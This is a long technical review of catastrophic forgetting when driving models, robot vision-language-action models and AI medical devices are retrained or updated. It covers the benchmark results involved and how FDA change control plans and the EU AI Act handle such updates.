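Mao and colleagues scored only written answers and did not drive a vehicle, even in simulation, so their test does not show that a lower KRR makes a car less safe. The best evidence would come from closed-loop tests, in which the model controls a simulated car and each action changes what happens next. Open-loop tests compare a planned path with a recorded one, so an early mistake never leads the car into a new situation.

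Driving training improves ordinary driving. Li and colleagues tested ReCogDrive on NAVSIM, a simulator that checks planned paths for collisions, comfort and progress. Other road users in NAVSIM do not react to the car. InternVL3 scored 83.3 when it was trained only to produce paths and 86.2 when it was trained on driving questions first. The finished ReCogDrive system scored 89.6, although it reported fewer rare hazards than its original model.

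Dong and colleagues came closer to testing rare scenes. They built planners on a pretrained model's vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, and tested them on Waymo's unusual scenes. The planner with a frozen encoder scored 8.17 out of 10 and the one with a fine-tuned encoder scored 8.13, on a scale that gives full marks for staying within a zone around the recorded path. Over five seconds, the average distance from the recorded path was 1.88 metres with the frozen encoder and 2.19 metres with the fine-tuned one.

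The advantage of freezing is small, was measured in an open-loop test, and depends on the encoder. With a weaker encoder trained only to classify everyday photographs, freezing gave 7.39, while fine-tuning a similar encoder gave 7.79. Freezing helps only if the pretrained model has learned enough to be worth preserving.

On Bench2Drive, a set of simulated closed-loop driving tasks, AutoMoT completed 70.0% successfully, or 74.1% with an extra step that refines the path, while ReCogDrive completed 45.5%. The two systems learned from different demonstrations and plan in different ways, so freezing AutoMoT's reasoning part may not explain the gap. Testing this would require a version of AutoMoT with a fine-tuned reasoning part, which the published comparison does not include.

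Bench2Drive scores may not depend much on pretrained knowledge. TransFuser++, which has no vision-language model, completed 67.3% of the tasks, the same share as SimLingo, which has one. When Huang and colleagues replaced AutoMoT's pretrained weights with random ones before training, its average path error in an open-loop test on everyday city driving rose from 0.32 to 0.36 metres. Losing all the pretrained knowledge added only four centimetres of error, so that test is unlikely to detect the loss of a quarter of it.

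The evidence is mixed on whether a model's written answers predict how well it drives. Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy on their questions and the error in its planned path. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports that models with better answers generally did better in closed-loop driving. The rank correlation was 0.66 for questions about locating and identifying things, 0.60 for questions about the scene as a whole, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

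These results do not necessarily conflict, because one study measured open-loop paths and the other measured closed-loop driving. In the closed-loop study, identifying things was the ability most closely correlated with driving performance, which gives some reason to take Mao and colleagues' object test seriously. But a correlation across different models does not establish that a model that loses this ability in fine-tuning will drive worse.

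A direct test would compare two copies of a driving system with the same planner, one with its pretrained part frozen and the other with that part fine-tuned. The developer would run both through the same rare scenes in a closed-loop simulator and count the scenes that only one copy handled safely.

### What developers have published

Car and chip companies have described several ways of using general knowledge in driving models. Researchers at Huazhong University and the carmaker Xiaomi built ReCogDrive, using 665,000 general examples in an explicit attempt to preserve an ability the model already had.

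NVIDIA also mixes driving data with data on other subjects. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model built on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions about images and video to teach it how the physical world works. NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving examples, along with data from robotics, healthcare, factories and other fields. The stated purpose was to improve the model for driving, but the mixture may also limit forgetting. Alpamayo 1.5's poor answers in CausalDriveBench are a reason to test whether it does.

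Knowledge could also disappear during distillation. Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller "student" models to copy them. Waymo says the students retain the large models' superior performance, but it publishes no figures on how much of Gemini's knowledge survives fine-tuning or distillation. If the training examples contain few strange scenes, the student has few chances to learn what the large model would do in them.

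Waymo also uses a separate system in the car to check each planned path. It tests new versions in simulation and releases them only after finding no unreasonable risk through its safety process. These safeguards could catch many dangerous results of forgetting even if no one measures the forgetting itself. The burning vehicle is a harder case because a path through a physically clear lane could pass a check for obstacles.

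Waymo's simulator, the Waymo World Model, could help to test such cases because it can generate rare scenes, such as a tornado, a flooded street and a car driving out of a fire (Waymo, 2026). The company could run the old and new versions of its driver through the same scenes and compare the results scene by scene. It would need to test the small models that run in the car, because a test of the large model would miss anything lost in distillation. Engineers have to think of each kind of scene before they can generate it, so the comparison would also need unusual, unforeseen events from real driving.

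## Whether models that output actions forget earlier skills

A driving model can forget rare hazards and still steer well on ordinary roads. It can also forget how to carry out an action, and most of the evidence about that comes from robot arms. The models involved, called vision-language-action models, are vision-language models extended to output the movements of a robot or vehicle. They learn a task from demonstrations, or recordings of a person guiding the robot through it.

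### Ten simulated tasks in a row

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two pretrained models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with three small models that learned to act from scratch. The pretrained models have about 3 billion weights each, and the small ones have 15 to 26 million. Each model learned ten simulated tasks in turn, such as putting a bowl on a stove, and the researchers repeated this with four sets of tasks.

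They measured forgetting as negative backward transfer (NBT). For task $k$ out of $K$,

$$\mathrm{NBT}_k = s_k(k) - \frac{s_k(k+1)+\dots+s_k(K)}{K-k},$$

where $s_k(t)$ is the success rate on task $k$ after training on task $t$. The overall NBT is the average over tasks. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time just after learning a task, and 80%, 50% and 80% of the time after each of three later tasks. NBT is 0.20, the average of the three drops. BWT would use only the last score and give −10 points. Unlike BWT, NBT is positive when a model forgets.

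The next table gives NBT when the developer keeps 20% or 2% of each old task's data for replay. The last column shows the hardest set, whose tasks differ most from one another.

| Model | 20% replay, all four sets | 2% replay, three easier sets | 2% replay, hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | −0.016 | 0.117 | 0.229 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.027 | 0.184 | 0.525 |
| BC-Transformer (small) | 0.245 | 0.463 | 0.382 |
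| BC-Diffusion Policy (small) | 0.127 | 0.520 | 0.591 |
| BC-ViT (small) | 0.193 | 0.492 | 0.308 |

Just after learning each task, GR00T succeeded 85% of the time and BC-Transformer 40%. GR00T later lost about 61% of its initial success rate and BC-Transformer about 95%, although GR00T's absolute loss was larger (0.525 compared with 0.382).

Without replay, the pretrained models forgot heavily, and EWC barely helped:

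| Model and task set | No replay | EWC | 20% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, putting groceries in a basket | 0.696 | 0.608 | −0.007 |
| GR00T, putting groceries in a basket | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.004 |
| Pi0, hardest set | 0.562 | 0.543 | −0.070 |
| GR00T, hardest set | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.082 |

On the groceries, GR00T lost more than three quarters of its original success rate. The paper's title is therefore true only of pretrained models that keep training on their old tasks. GR00T's vision and language parts were frozen throughout, so all its forgetting came from the part that produces movements. Driving systems that freeze their pretrained part, as AutoMoT does, may likewise retain their knowledge of a scene but still forget how to act in it.

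Model size may explain some of the retention that Liu, Kim and colleagues credit to pretraining. With 20% replay, a full-sized Pi0 trained from scratch also forgot nothing on average over three task sets, while smaller versions forgot more. But the Pi0 trained from scratch learned new tasks less well, with a success rate of 66% against 86% for the pretrained one. Pretraining reduced forgetting more when few old examples were available.

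### How quickly a lost skill returns

Some of the lost skills came back quickly. Liu, Kim and colleagues let Pi0 forget a task by training it on the next one with almost no replay. They then retrained the model on the forgotten task, starting from its vision and language part. Pi0 regained its best score in 6% to 10.5% of the original training steps. BC-Transformer needed 33% of its original steps on one task set and 136% to 187% on the others.

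This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the experiment with invented biographies, because the retraining used every demonstration of the lost task, whereas the biography retraining left out the facts being tested. The task learned in between was often similar, such as putting butter instead of barbecue sauce into the same basket, so it may also have helped the model relearn the lost task. A useful control would be a model that had learned the butter task but never the sauce task.

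The practical value is also limited, because a developer who still has all the old demonstrations could have replayed some of them and avoided the loss.

### The same test on real robots

Simulated tests may make robot models look more reliable than they are. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, point out that simulated tasks resemble one another and may already appear in the pretraining data. They recorded 4,000 demonstrations of ten tasks on a pair of physical robot arms. Five tasks, such as hanging a cup on a rack, needed one arm, and five, such as folding a T-shirt, needed both. The model was Pi0.5, a 2.7-billion-weight successor to Pi0. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for each completed step.

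| Training | One-arm tasks, final score | BWT | Two-arm tasks, final score | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| In sequence, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| In sequence, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

With real data, as in simulation, the model forgot heavily without replay and hardly at all with it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real data cause more forgetting than simulated data, but the two studies used different models, scoring and measures of forgetting. Zhu and colleagues did not test a small model, so their results do not show whether pretraining helped. They also used one random seed and one robot platform.

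Replaying just one stored demonstration per task greatly reduced forgetting on the one-arm tasks, raising backward transfer (BWT) from −81.0 to −9.0. BWT also rose with the share of training steps that used old data, from −21.1 at 5% to +1.5 at 20%. At 50%, the model retained even more but learned new tasks less well.

The settings did not work for a sequence that alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks. Training on one-arm tasks damaged skills that needed both arms, until Zhu and colleagues increased the replay and used twice as much two-arm data as one-arm data. After these changes, BWT averaged −2.7. A developer who adds a different kind of task can expect to adjust the replay and test again.

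### When the scale of movement changes

A robot can also lose a skill because its software interprets the model's output differently. Robot models usually output numbers on a scale of about −1 to 1. For a movement $a$, the scaled value is

$$\tilde a = 2\,\frac{a-q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}}-q_{\text{low}}}-1 ,$$

where $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ are nearly the smallest and largest movements in some reference data. If they are −0.1 and 0.1 radians, an output of 1 turns a joint by 0.1 radians. If the developer recalculates them as −0.5 and 0.5 after adding a task, the same output turns the joint five times as far.

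In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same robot tasks. When they recalculated the scale at each stage, BWT averaged −22.7 despite replay. Keeping the scale from the first task avoided the forgetting but made the result depend on task order. The one-arm score fell from 97.2 to 45.7 when the sequence began with pressing a button, which takes only small movements. BWT was still +0.1, because the model had never learned the later tasks well enough to lose much. Setting the scale in advance from eight recordings of the robot's expected movements gave an average score of 95.3 over four sequences.

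### Updating a driving planner

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest driving study to these experiments. It updates two planners on real driving records, one group at a time, with seven groups divided by type of scene instead of by city. A planner takes the positions of nearby road users, a map and a route, and outputs the car's path. The two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, have 2 million and 6 million weights, so neither is a foundation model.

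Each updated planner was compared with the version it would replace in 56 closed-loop simulations of 20 seconds each. A planner passes a scene if it causes no collision, stays on the drivable area, goes in the right direction and makes reasonable progress. The driving score runs from 0 to 1. Gradient projection, a method related to GEM, limits the directions in which an adapter can change.

| Planner and update method | Score before | Score after | Passes lost | Passes gained |
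|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights | 0.528 | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, one adapter | 0.528 | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapter and replay | 0.528 | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| PlanTF, adapter and projection | 0.528 | 0.406 | 9 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, all weights | 0.823 | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, one adapter | 0.823 | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapter and replay | 0.823 | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
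| Diffusion Planner, adapter and projection | 0.823 | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

Replay and projection prevented most of the damage to Diffusion Planner, but no method measurably improved either planner in any of the 24 main runs. On a larger set of 630 scenes, all eight updated planners in the table scored below the originals. Planners trained on all seven groups together did not beat the originals either, so forgetting cannot be the only reason the updates failed.

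BWT missed the loss in PlanTF because it leaves out the score of the version in service. With seven groups,

$$\text{total change} = \text{change when just learned} + \tfrac{6}{7}\,\mathrm{BWT}.$$

Averaged over 12 runs, PlanTF already scored 0.130 lower than the old version right after training on each group. BWT was only −0.007. A developer who looked only at BWT would have seen almost no forgetting and missed that the planner had become clearly worse.

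Open-loop tests were misleading too. PlanTF planned paths closer to the recorded ones in 6 of the 12 runs, but drove worse in closed-loop simulation in all 12.

The order of updates affected whether the final version looked safe. Training on one group, labelled "stationary", badly damaged Diffusion Planner's adapter wherever it came in the sequence. The final score was 0.318 when this group came last, but 0.776 when it came first, because later training repaired most of the damage. A maker that released every version would have put the damaged one on the road in either case. Li, Mao and colleagues suspect that their training recipe contributed to the damage because, unlike the planner's original developers, they did not average the weights over training steps.

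The study replayed only data from the groups added after deployment, not the original training data. On high-speed scenes, which none of the updates included, Diffusion Planner's average path error rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres even with replay. Developers therefore have reason to keep a test set for situations that no update is meant to change.

### New cities and regions

Training on one place at a time causes forgetting in models that predict how other vehicles will move. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained one such model on eight junctions, roundabouts and merging roads from several countries, one site at a time. With plain training, the model forgot earlier sites. The paper's replay method reduced this forgetting by up to 74%.

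The closest evidence for planners comes from *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026). Li, Javanmardi and colleagues took a planner that already had adapters for four areas, including two university campuses, and adapted it to a new suburban district using 20 scenes. They measured how far each planned path moved sideways from the direction of the starting lane. In the new district, this distance fell from 12.4 metres to between about 4 and 8. Without replay or EWC, the distance rose in the old areas by a total of 17 to 38 metres, or roughly 4 to 9 metres per area. Replaying 50 scenes from each old area cut the total rise to 0.9 metres.

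These distances measure safety poorly because a correct turn also moves the car sideways. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found the same problem when they trained the planner on three cities and tested it on a fourth. In Singapore, the sideways distance fell from 8.6 to 5.6 metres, but the car left the drivable area more often and its closed-loop driving score fell from 0.858 to 0.598.

New versions can also do worse in familiar cities. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) describes updated driving models that gained 0.053 on the scenes used to judge them during development. They lost 0.045 on unseen recordings from the same cities and 0.089 in Boston, which was new to them. Developers therefore need to test updates on fresh recordings from the old cities as well as the new one.

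There is less evidence on vision-language-action models that drive. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that too many rounds of reinforcement learning lowered its model's success rate in simulation from 55% to 45%. The paper attributes the drop to catastrophic forgetting, but the overall score does not show which earlier skills the model lost.

### From a tabletop to a road

Robot experiments can detect when a model loses most of a skill, but road safety depends on much rarer failures. Hong and colleagues tested each task ten times, and ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%. A developer would need to test a car on about 3,000 scenes of a given kind without a failure to be reasonably confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such scenes. *ContinualDrive* used 56 scenes, which is enough to reliably detect only changes in the driving score of at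 least about 0.14 to 0.17.

Other road users also react to what the car does, whereas a bowl stays where it is while the robot reaches for it. If a planner delays the car at a junction, the driver behind may brake or another driver may pull out. *ContinualDrive* includes a version of its test in which other vehicles respond using a simple rule for following the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements, so the test can miss failures that depend on how they react.

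A robot that drops a cup can usually try again, and the real-robot scoring included partial credit for grasping it, but a car that recognises a pedestrian and brakes too late may not get a second chance. A few hundred steps of retraining might restore the lost skill, but only after somebody notices that it is missing.

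## How medical device regulators handle AI updates

In the United States, the maker of a diagnostic model has to test whether a new version has lost a skill before it reaches patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether those tests are good enough. The maker must normally apply to the FDA again before releasing a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which can include retraining the model.

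A December 2022 law created an exception that lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker may release the changes listed in it without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Agency staff explained in the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same title and three parts. The reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), a newsletter from a consulting firm that is not part of the agency. The guidance is not binding, but a maker must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan,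 the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on new data of the same kind, to accept images from another brand of scanner, or to support a patient group for which it previously had too little data. The description also covers how often the device will be updated, whether people or software will do it, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan cannot change the device's intended use.

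The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. It includes pass marks that the maker sets in advance. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It compares each changed version with the unmodified device, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. This matters for forgetting because two updates that are harmless separately can do damage in sequence. But the maker writes the assessment for its original application, usually before training any later versions, so the assessment is mostly a prediction.

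The FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model raises fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin, so the maker releases it without a new application. In another, the maker notices that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no tests for prediction, so the maker must apply again before advertising this ability.

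A manufacturer has a commercial reason to notice and report a new ability, but it will find a lost ability only if the protocol includes a test that covers it.

### Testing old performance after retraining

The guidance deals with forgetting mainly through its recommendations on performance tests. The FDA expects the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The maker should also check any specification that the update was not meant to change but might have affected.

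Each update needs to be compared with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the original has a sensitivity of 95% and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose 2 points and leave sensitivity at 85%. Comparison with the original would keep it from falling below 93%. But if the maker compared each version only with the original, one update could raise sensitivity to 98% and the next could lower it to 94% and still pass, despite being 4 points worse than the version doctors were using.

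If a new version misses a pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Repeated tests on the same cases make passing by chance more likely, so the FDA asks how the maker will stop its developers from learning too much about the test set.

An appendix lists further questions for makers. The FDA offers these as points to consider, and not all of them apply to every device. They cover high-risk patient groups, difficult cases, and whether a gain in specificity (the share of healthy people the device correctly clears) lowers sensitivity too much. Another question is whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data through the new version and tell users about clinically meaningful differences, which would be close to an item-level comparison. In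 the alarm example, the FDA does not specify an acceptable loss of sensitivity, but leaves the maker to propose a number for the agency to judge.

One update made under a plan was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker also had to compare it with the previous version in separate patient groups and confirm that it was not worse by more than a set margin. This comparison protects against forgetting better than an overall target does, but only in the groups the maker chose to examine.

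US law also limits how far a gradual decline can spread to other products. Under the 510(k) route, a maker can bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. A version that has worsened under its plan therefore cannot serve as the standard for a new device unless the FDA has since cleared that version in another application.

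### Devices that keep learning by themselves

The guidance applies both to locked devices that people update and to devices that update automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Both need the same three-part plan, but the FDA considers automatic updates more complex. It suggests that makers set limits on how far an automatic update can go, and recommends discussing such plans with the agency before applying.

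Automatic updating removes the pause between training and release for people to run the old tests. To keep the same protection, the software would have to test each update itself and reject any that failed. The protocol would need to specify which test cases the software uses, where it stores them and who replaces them when they become outdated.

Automatic updates are also harder to check if they differ by hospital. If 100 hospitals each have a copy that learns from local patients, the maker soon has 100 different models, and a test result from one is only weak evidence about the others.

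### How often makers retrain

Makers of AI medical devices rarely report retraining them. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) grouped 567 FDA approvals, the latest from July 2023, into 416 separate AI devices. Of these, 101 had received at least one update, but makers reported retraining only six on new data. For three of the six, they gave some indication of how much data they had used.

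The count of six devices with changed weights is probably too low. Another 55 devices gained a new prediction task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. Thirteen had a change to the model's design, and the makers of 22 reported a change to the model without specifying it. Many of these updates must have involved some training. The approvals also leave out any change that the maker judged too small to need an application.

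Wu and colleagues suggest that makers gain more from advertising new features than from improving an existing model. Retraining also requires new data, experts to label it and often another application. A PCCP should reduce the need for new applications, but few devices have one. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those plans, 83% reported a modification protocol and 72% an impact assessment. The missing parts may exist in confidential documents, but outsiders cannot assess the tests described there.

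The newer figures do not measure how often makers now retrain. A plan permits a maker to retrain, but the maker may never do so. If it does, it files no new application, so a search of approvals like the one by Wu and colleagues would miss the update. The FDA recommends describing such changes in the device's labelling, so labels are a better place to look. Checking them would be a large job, because the agency's registry contained 1,430 AI devices when Youn downloaded it on 1 March 2026.

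### What retraining cost the original hospital

Wu and colleagues also tested what could happen if makers retrained more often. They trained models to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays from one of three US hospitals. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 X-rays from another hospital and tested it on X-rays from both. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Boston is Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and NIH is the National Institutes of Health hospital in Maryland.

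| First trained at | Retrained at | New hospital, before and after | Original hospital, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Boston | 0.830, 0.867 | 0.853, 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823, 0.835 | 0.853, 0.632 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.799, 0.821 | 0.878, 0.717 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.782, 0.850 | 0.878, 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727, 0.809 | 0.835, 0.739 |
| NIH | Boston | 0.645, 0.883 | 0.835, 0.691 |

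Every model improved at the new hospital and got worse at the original one. The average loss was 0.176, more than twice the average gain, and the loss was larger than the gain in five of the six cases. If the maker had tested only on X-rays from the new hospital, all six updates would have looked like improvements.

Makers could probably avoid much of this loss, so the experiment is best read as a warning about careless retraining. Wu and colleagues updated all the weights for a fixed number of steps, without using replay or adjusting the training settings. They did not try a lower learning rate, which has greatly reduced forgetting in some language models.

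Another remedy is to give each hospital its own version, so that the original hospital keeps the model that works there. The FDA's guidance allows a plan to include such local changes. Each version needs its own tests, and if a hospital buys a new scanner or merges with another, its data may no longer match the data its version learned from.

### A changed model or a changed test set

Device makers often update the test set along with the model, because patients and scanners change. A higher score can then mean that the model has improved or that the new test is easier. FDA scientists proposed three measurements to help tell these apart in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026). The measurements are research tools, not an FDA requirement. The paper uses $M_V$ for the model after update $V$, $D_V$ for the test set at that stage, and $S(M|D)$ for the score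 of model $M$ on test set $D$.

Learning is the difference between the new and old models on the new test set:

$$\text{learning} = S(M_V|D_V) - S(M_{V-1}|D_V).$$

Potential is how much worse the old model does on the new test set than on the old one:

$$\text{potential} = S(M_{V-1}|D_{V-1}) - S(M_{V-1}|D_V).$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the old model's score on the new test set, which leaves the change that a simple before-and-after comparison would report:

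$$\text{learning} - \text{potential} = S(M_V|D_V) - S(M_{V-1}|D_{V-1}).$$

The first two rows of the next table are examples from Burgon and colleagues. The third uses the Stanford pneumothorax model's scores before and after retraining in Boston.

| Case | Old model, old test | Old model, new test | New model, new test | Change in score | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
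| Better model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Stanford, then Boston | 0.853 | 0.830 | 0.867 | +0.014 | +0.037 | +0.023 |

In the first two cases the score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, but only the second model has learned anything. In the third, the Boston test was slightly harder for the old model, but retraining raised the score by more than the harder test lowered it.

None of these columns reveals that the retrained model's score at Stanford fell to 0.688. Retention, the third measurement, does. It is a weighted average of the new model's scores on all the earlier test sets:

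$$\text{retention} = \sum_{v=0}^{V-1} W(V-1-v)\,S(M_V|D_v), \qquad W(t) \propto e^{-\lambda t},$$

with the weights scaled so that they add up to 1. The constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly older test sets lose importance, and Burgon and colleagues set it to 0.5. The Stanford model has only one earlier test set, so its retention is simply 0.688.

One weakness of retention as a measure of forgetting is that it gives a model's current score, whereas backward transfer (BWT) gives the change in score. A retention of 0.688 could come from a model that used to score 0.853 or from one that never scored higher than 0.688. The maker can correct this by calculating the same weighted average for the old model and subtracting it from the new model's retention. For the Stanford model, the difference is −0.165.

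The weights can also hide a loss on the oldest data. After four updates with $\lambda = 0.5$, the most recent of the earlier test sets counts for about 46% of retention and the original one for about 10%. If the model lost 20 points on the original test set and nothing elsewhere, retention would fall by only 2 points. Burgon and colleagues give older data less weight because patients and clinical practice change, and they note that makers can adjust the rate. If the original hospital still uses the device, its test set should probably keep its full weight.

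### Three simulated changes of population

Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on a small image model that classified X-rays as showing a disease or not. They defined populations by which of two public collections an image came from and which of two X-ray techniques produced it. They updated the model four times. At each stage they used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. They repeated every experiment 25 times.

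| Experiment | AUROC over the updates | Learning and potential | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradual shift | Fairly stable | Learning closely followed potential | Fairly stable |
| Same shift, only the last layer trainable | Fell gradually | Learning never reached potential | Fairly stable |
| Two shifts, three populations | Rose unevenly | Both peaked when a new population appeared | Rose at the third update, when AUROC fell |

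The second experiment shows how the measurements can identify a cause. The score fell while retention stayed steady, so the model had kept its old skills but was failing to learn the new population. In the first experiment, which used the same data with all layers trainable, the model adapted to the new population, so the frozen layers were very likely responsible for the failure.

In the third experiment, AUROC was highest after the second update. Potential was lowest then, which means the test had become easier for the old model. A manufacturer that looked only at AUROC might have credited the update for the higher score.

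Potential can be high even when there is nothing to learn. If a new scanner produces blurred images, the old model will do worse on them, but so might any model. When learning falls below potential, a maker should therefore check the images before concluding that its training was poor.

The experiments were also a mild test of forgetting, because each stage's data included some of the previous stage's, which works like replay and probably helped retention. Burgon and colleagues do not report a collapse of retention in any of the three experiments, so it is not yet clear how well the measurement detects severe forgetting. Applying it to the pneumothorax experiment would be a good test, because the loss there was large.

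To use these measurements, a maker has to keep the old model usable and keep every earlier test set. Keeping the old test sets may conflict with other good practice, since the FDA asks makers how they will add to or replace older data so that tests reflect current patients, and whether they will remove obsolete data. A maker can meet both needs by using recent cases for its main test and old cases only to measure retention.

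### The case for updating

Keeping a model locked also has risks, because patients and medical practice change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues studied this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model, a small recurrent network, predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Changes in how often a hospital ordered two blood tests lowered the model's AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

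Hospitals may not learn the right answers soon enough to notice such a decline, so Subasri and colleagues monitored the model's outputs. They used a statistical test to compare outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones, and a significant difference triggered an update.

A simulation of this system used records from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. Triggered updates worked better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model locked. The best settings allowed an update every 120 days and used data from the previous 60 days. Longer training caused catastrophic forgetting and overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data.

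The size of the benefit is doubtful. Subasri and colleagues report that AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher with triggered updates than with the locked model, but this figure may be a misprint. The model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnosis groups they describe. Even if the updated model reached 0.87, the locked one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. They also appear to have chosen the update settings and measured the benefit on the same 18 months of records, which would make the best settings look better than they would on new data.

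The direction of the result is more believable, since a model trained before 2019 had no COVID-19 patients in its training data. But in the same study, a model's performance at academic hospitals steadily declined as it was fine-tuned on more data from community hospitals.

A regulator has to compare the risk of updating with the risk of waiting. If a locked model's sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 85% because the patient population has changed, an update that restores it to 93% is worth having, even though 93% is below the sensitivity at the original approval. To compare the old and new versions fairly, the regulator needs results from both on current patients, along with the usual check for forgetting on earlier ones.

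### How many cases a test needs

Pass marks are useful only if the test is large enough to tell a pass from a failure. To measure a sensitivity $p$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, the maker needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases with the disease. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 2 points,

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} \approx 460 .$$

If one scan in 200 shows the disease, the maker would need about 91,000 unselected scans to find about 456 cases. To measure sensitivity with the same precision in each of five equal-sized patient groups, it would need about 2,300 cases, or 456,000 scans. The 150 patients with the disease in each of Burgon and colleagues' test sets would give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

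Comparing two versions is cheaper if both read the same scans. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 95%, but the new version misses 2% of the cases that the old one found and finds another 2% that the old one missed. The versions then disagree on 4% of the cases, and the number needed to measure the change in sensitivity to within 2 points is

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.04}{0.02^2} \approx 380 .$$

If the maker tested each version on a different set of scans, it would need about 910 cases per version. Testing both versions on the same scans takes fewer cases, which is another reason to keep the old version running.

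Makers can reduce the cost further by collecting known cases from hospital archives, and the FDA's questions allow for this enrichment. But an archive contains only the cases that doctors found. If those are easier than the ones doctors missed, the test will overstate sensitivity. The test can still show whether the new version does worse than the old one on the archived cases.

### Planned changes in European law

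The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

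González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, find that both US and EU rules let a maker describe future changes at the start and then make them without a second approval, provided that they don't alter the intended use or introduce new risks. The procedures differ because the United States has one agency for devices, while the EU relies on organisations called notified bodies. In the EU, a maker must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, so a change that the AI Act exempts could still need a review under that regulation. Such a review can be slow. In July 2023, only seven of 35 notified bodies in one survey offered an audit within a year.

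González and colleagues point out that neither set of rules defines what counts as better or worse performance. They recommend that makers decide before approval what to do if a new version is better for some patients or findings and worse for others. Forgetting creates this situation, and after training a maker has a commercial reason to emphasize the gains.

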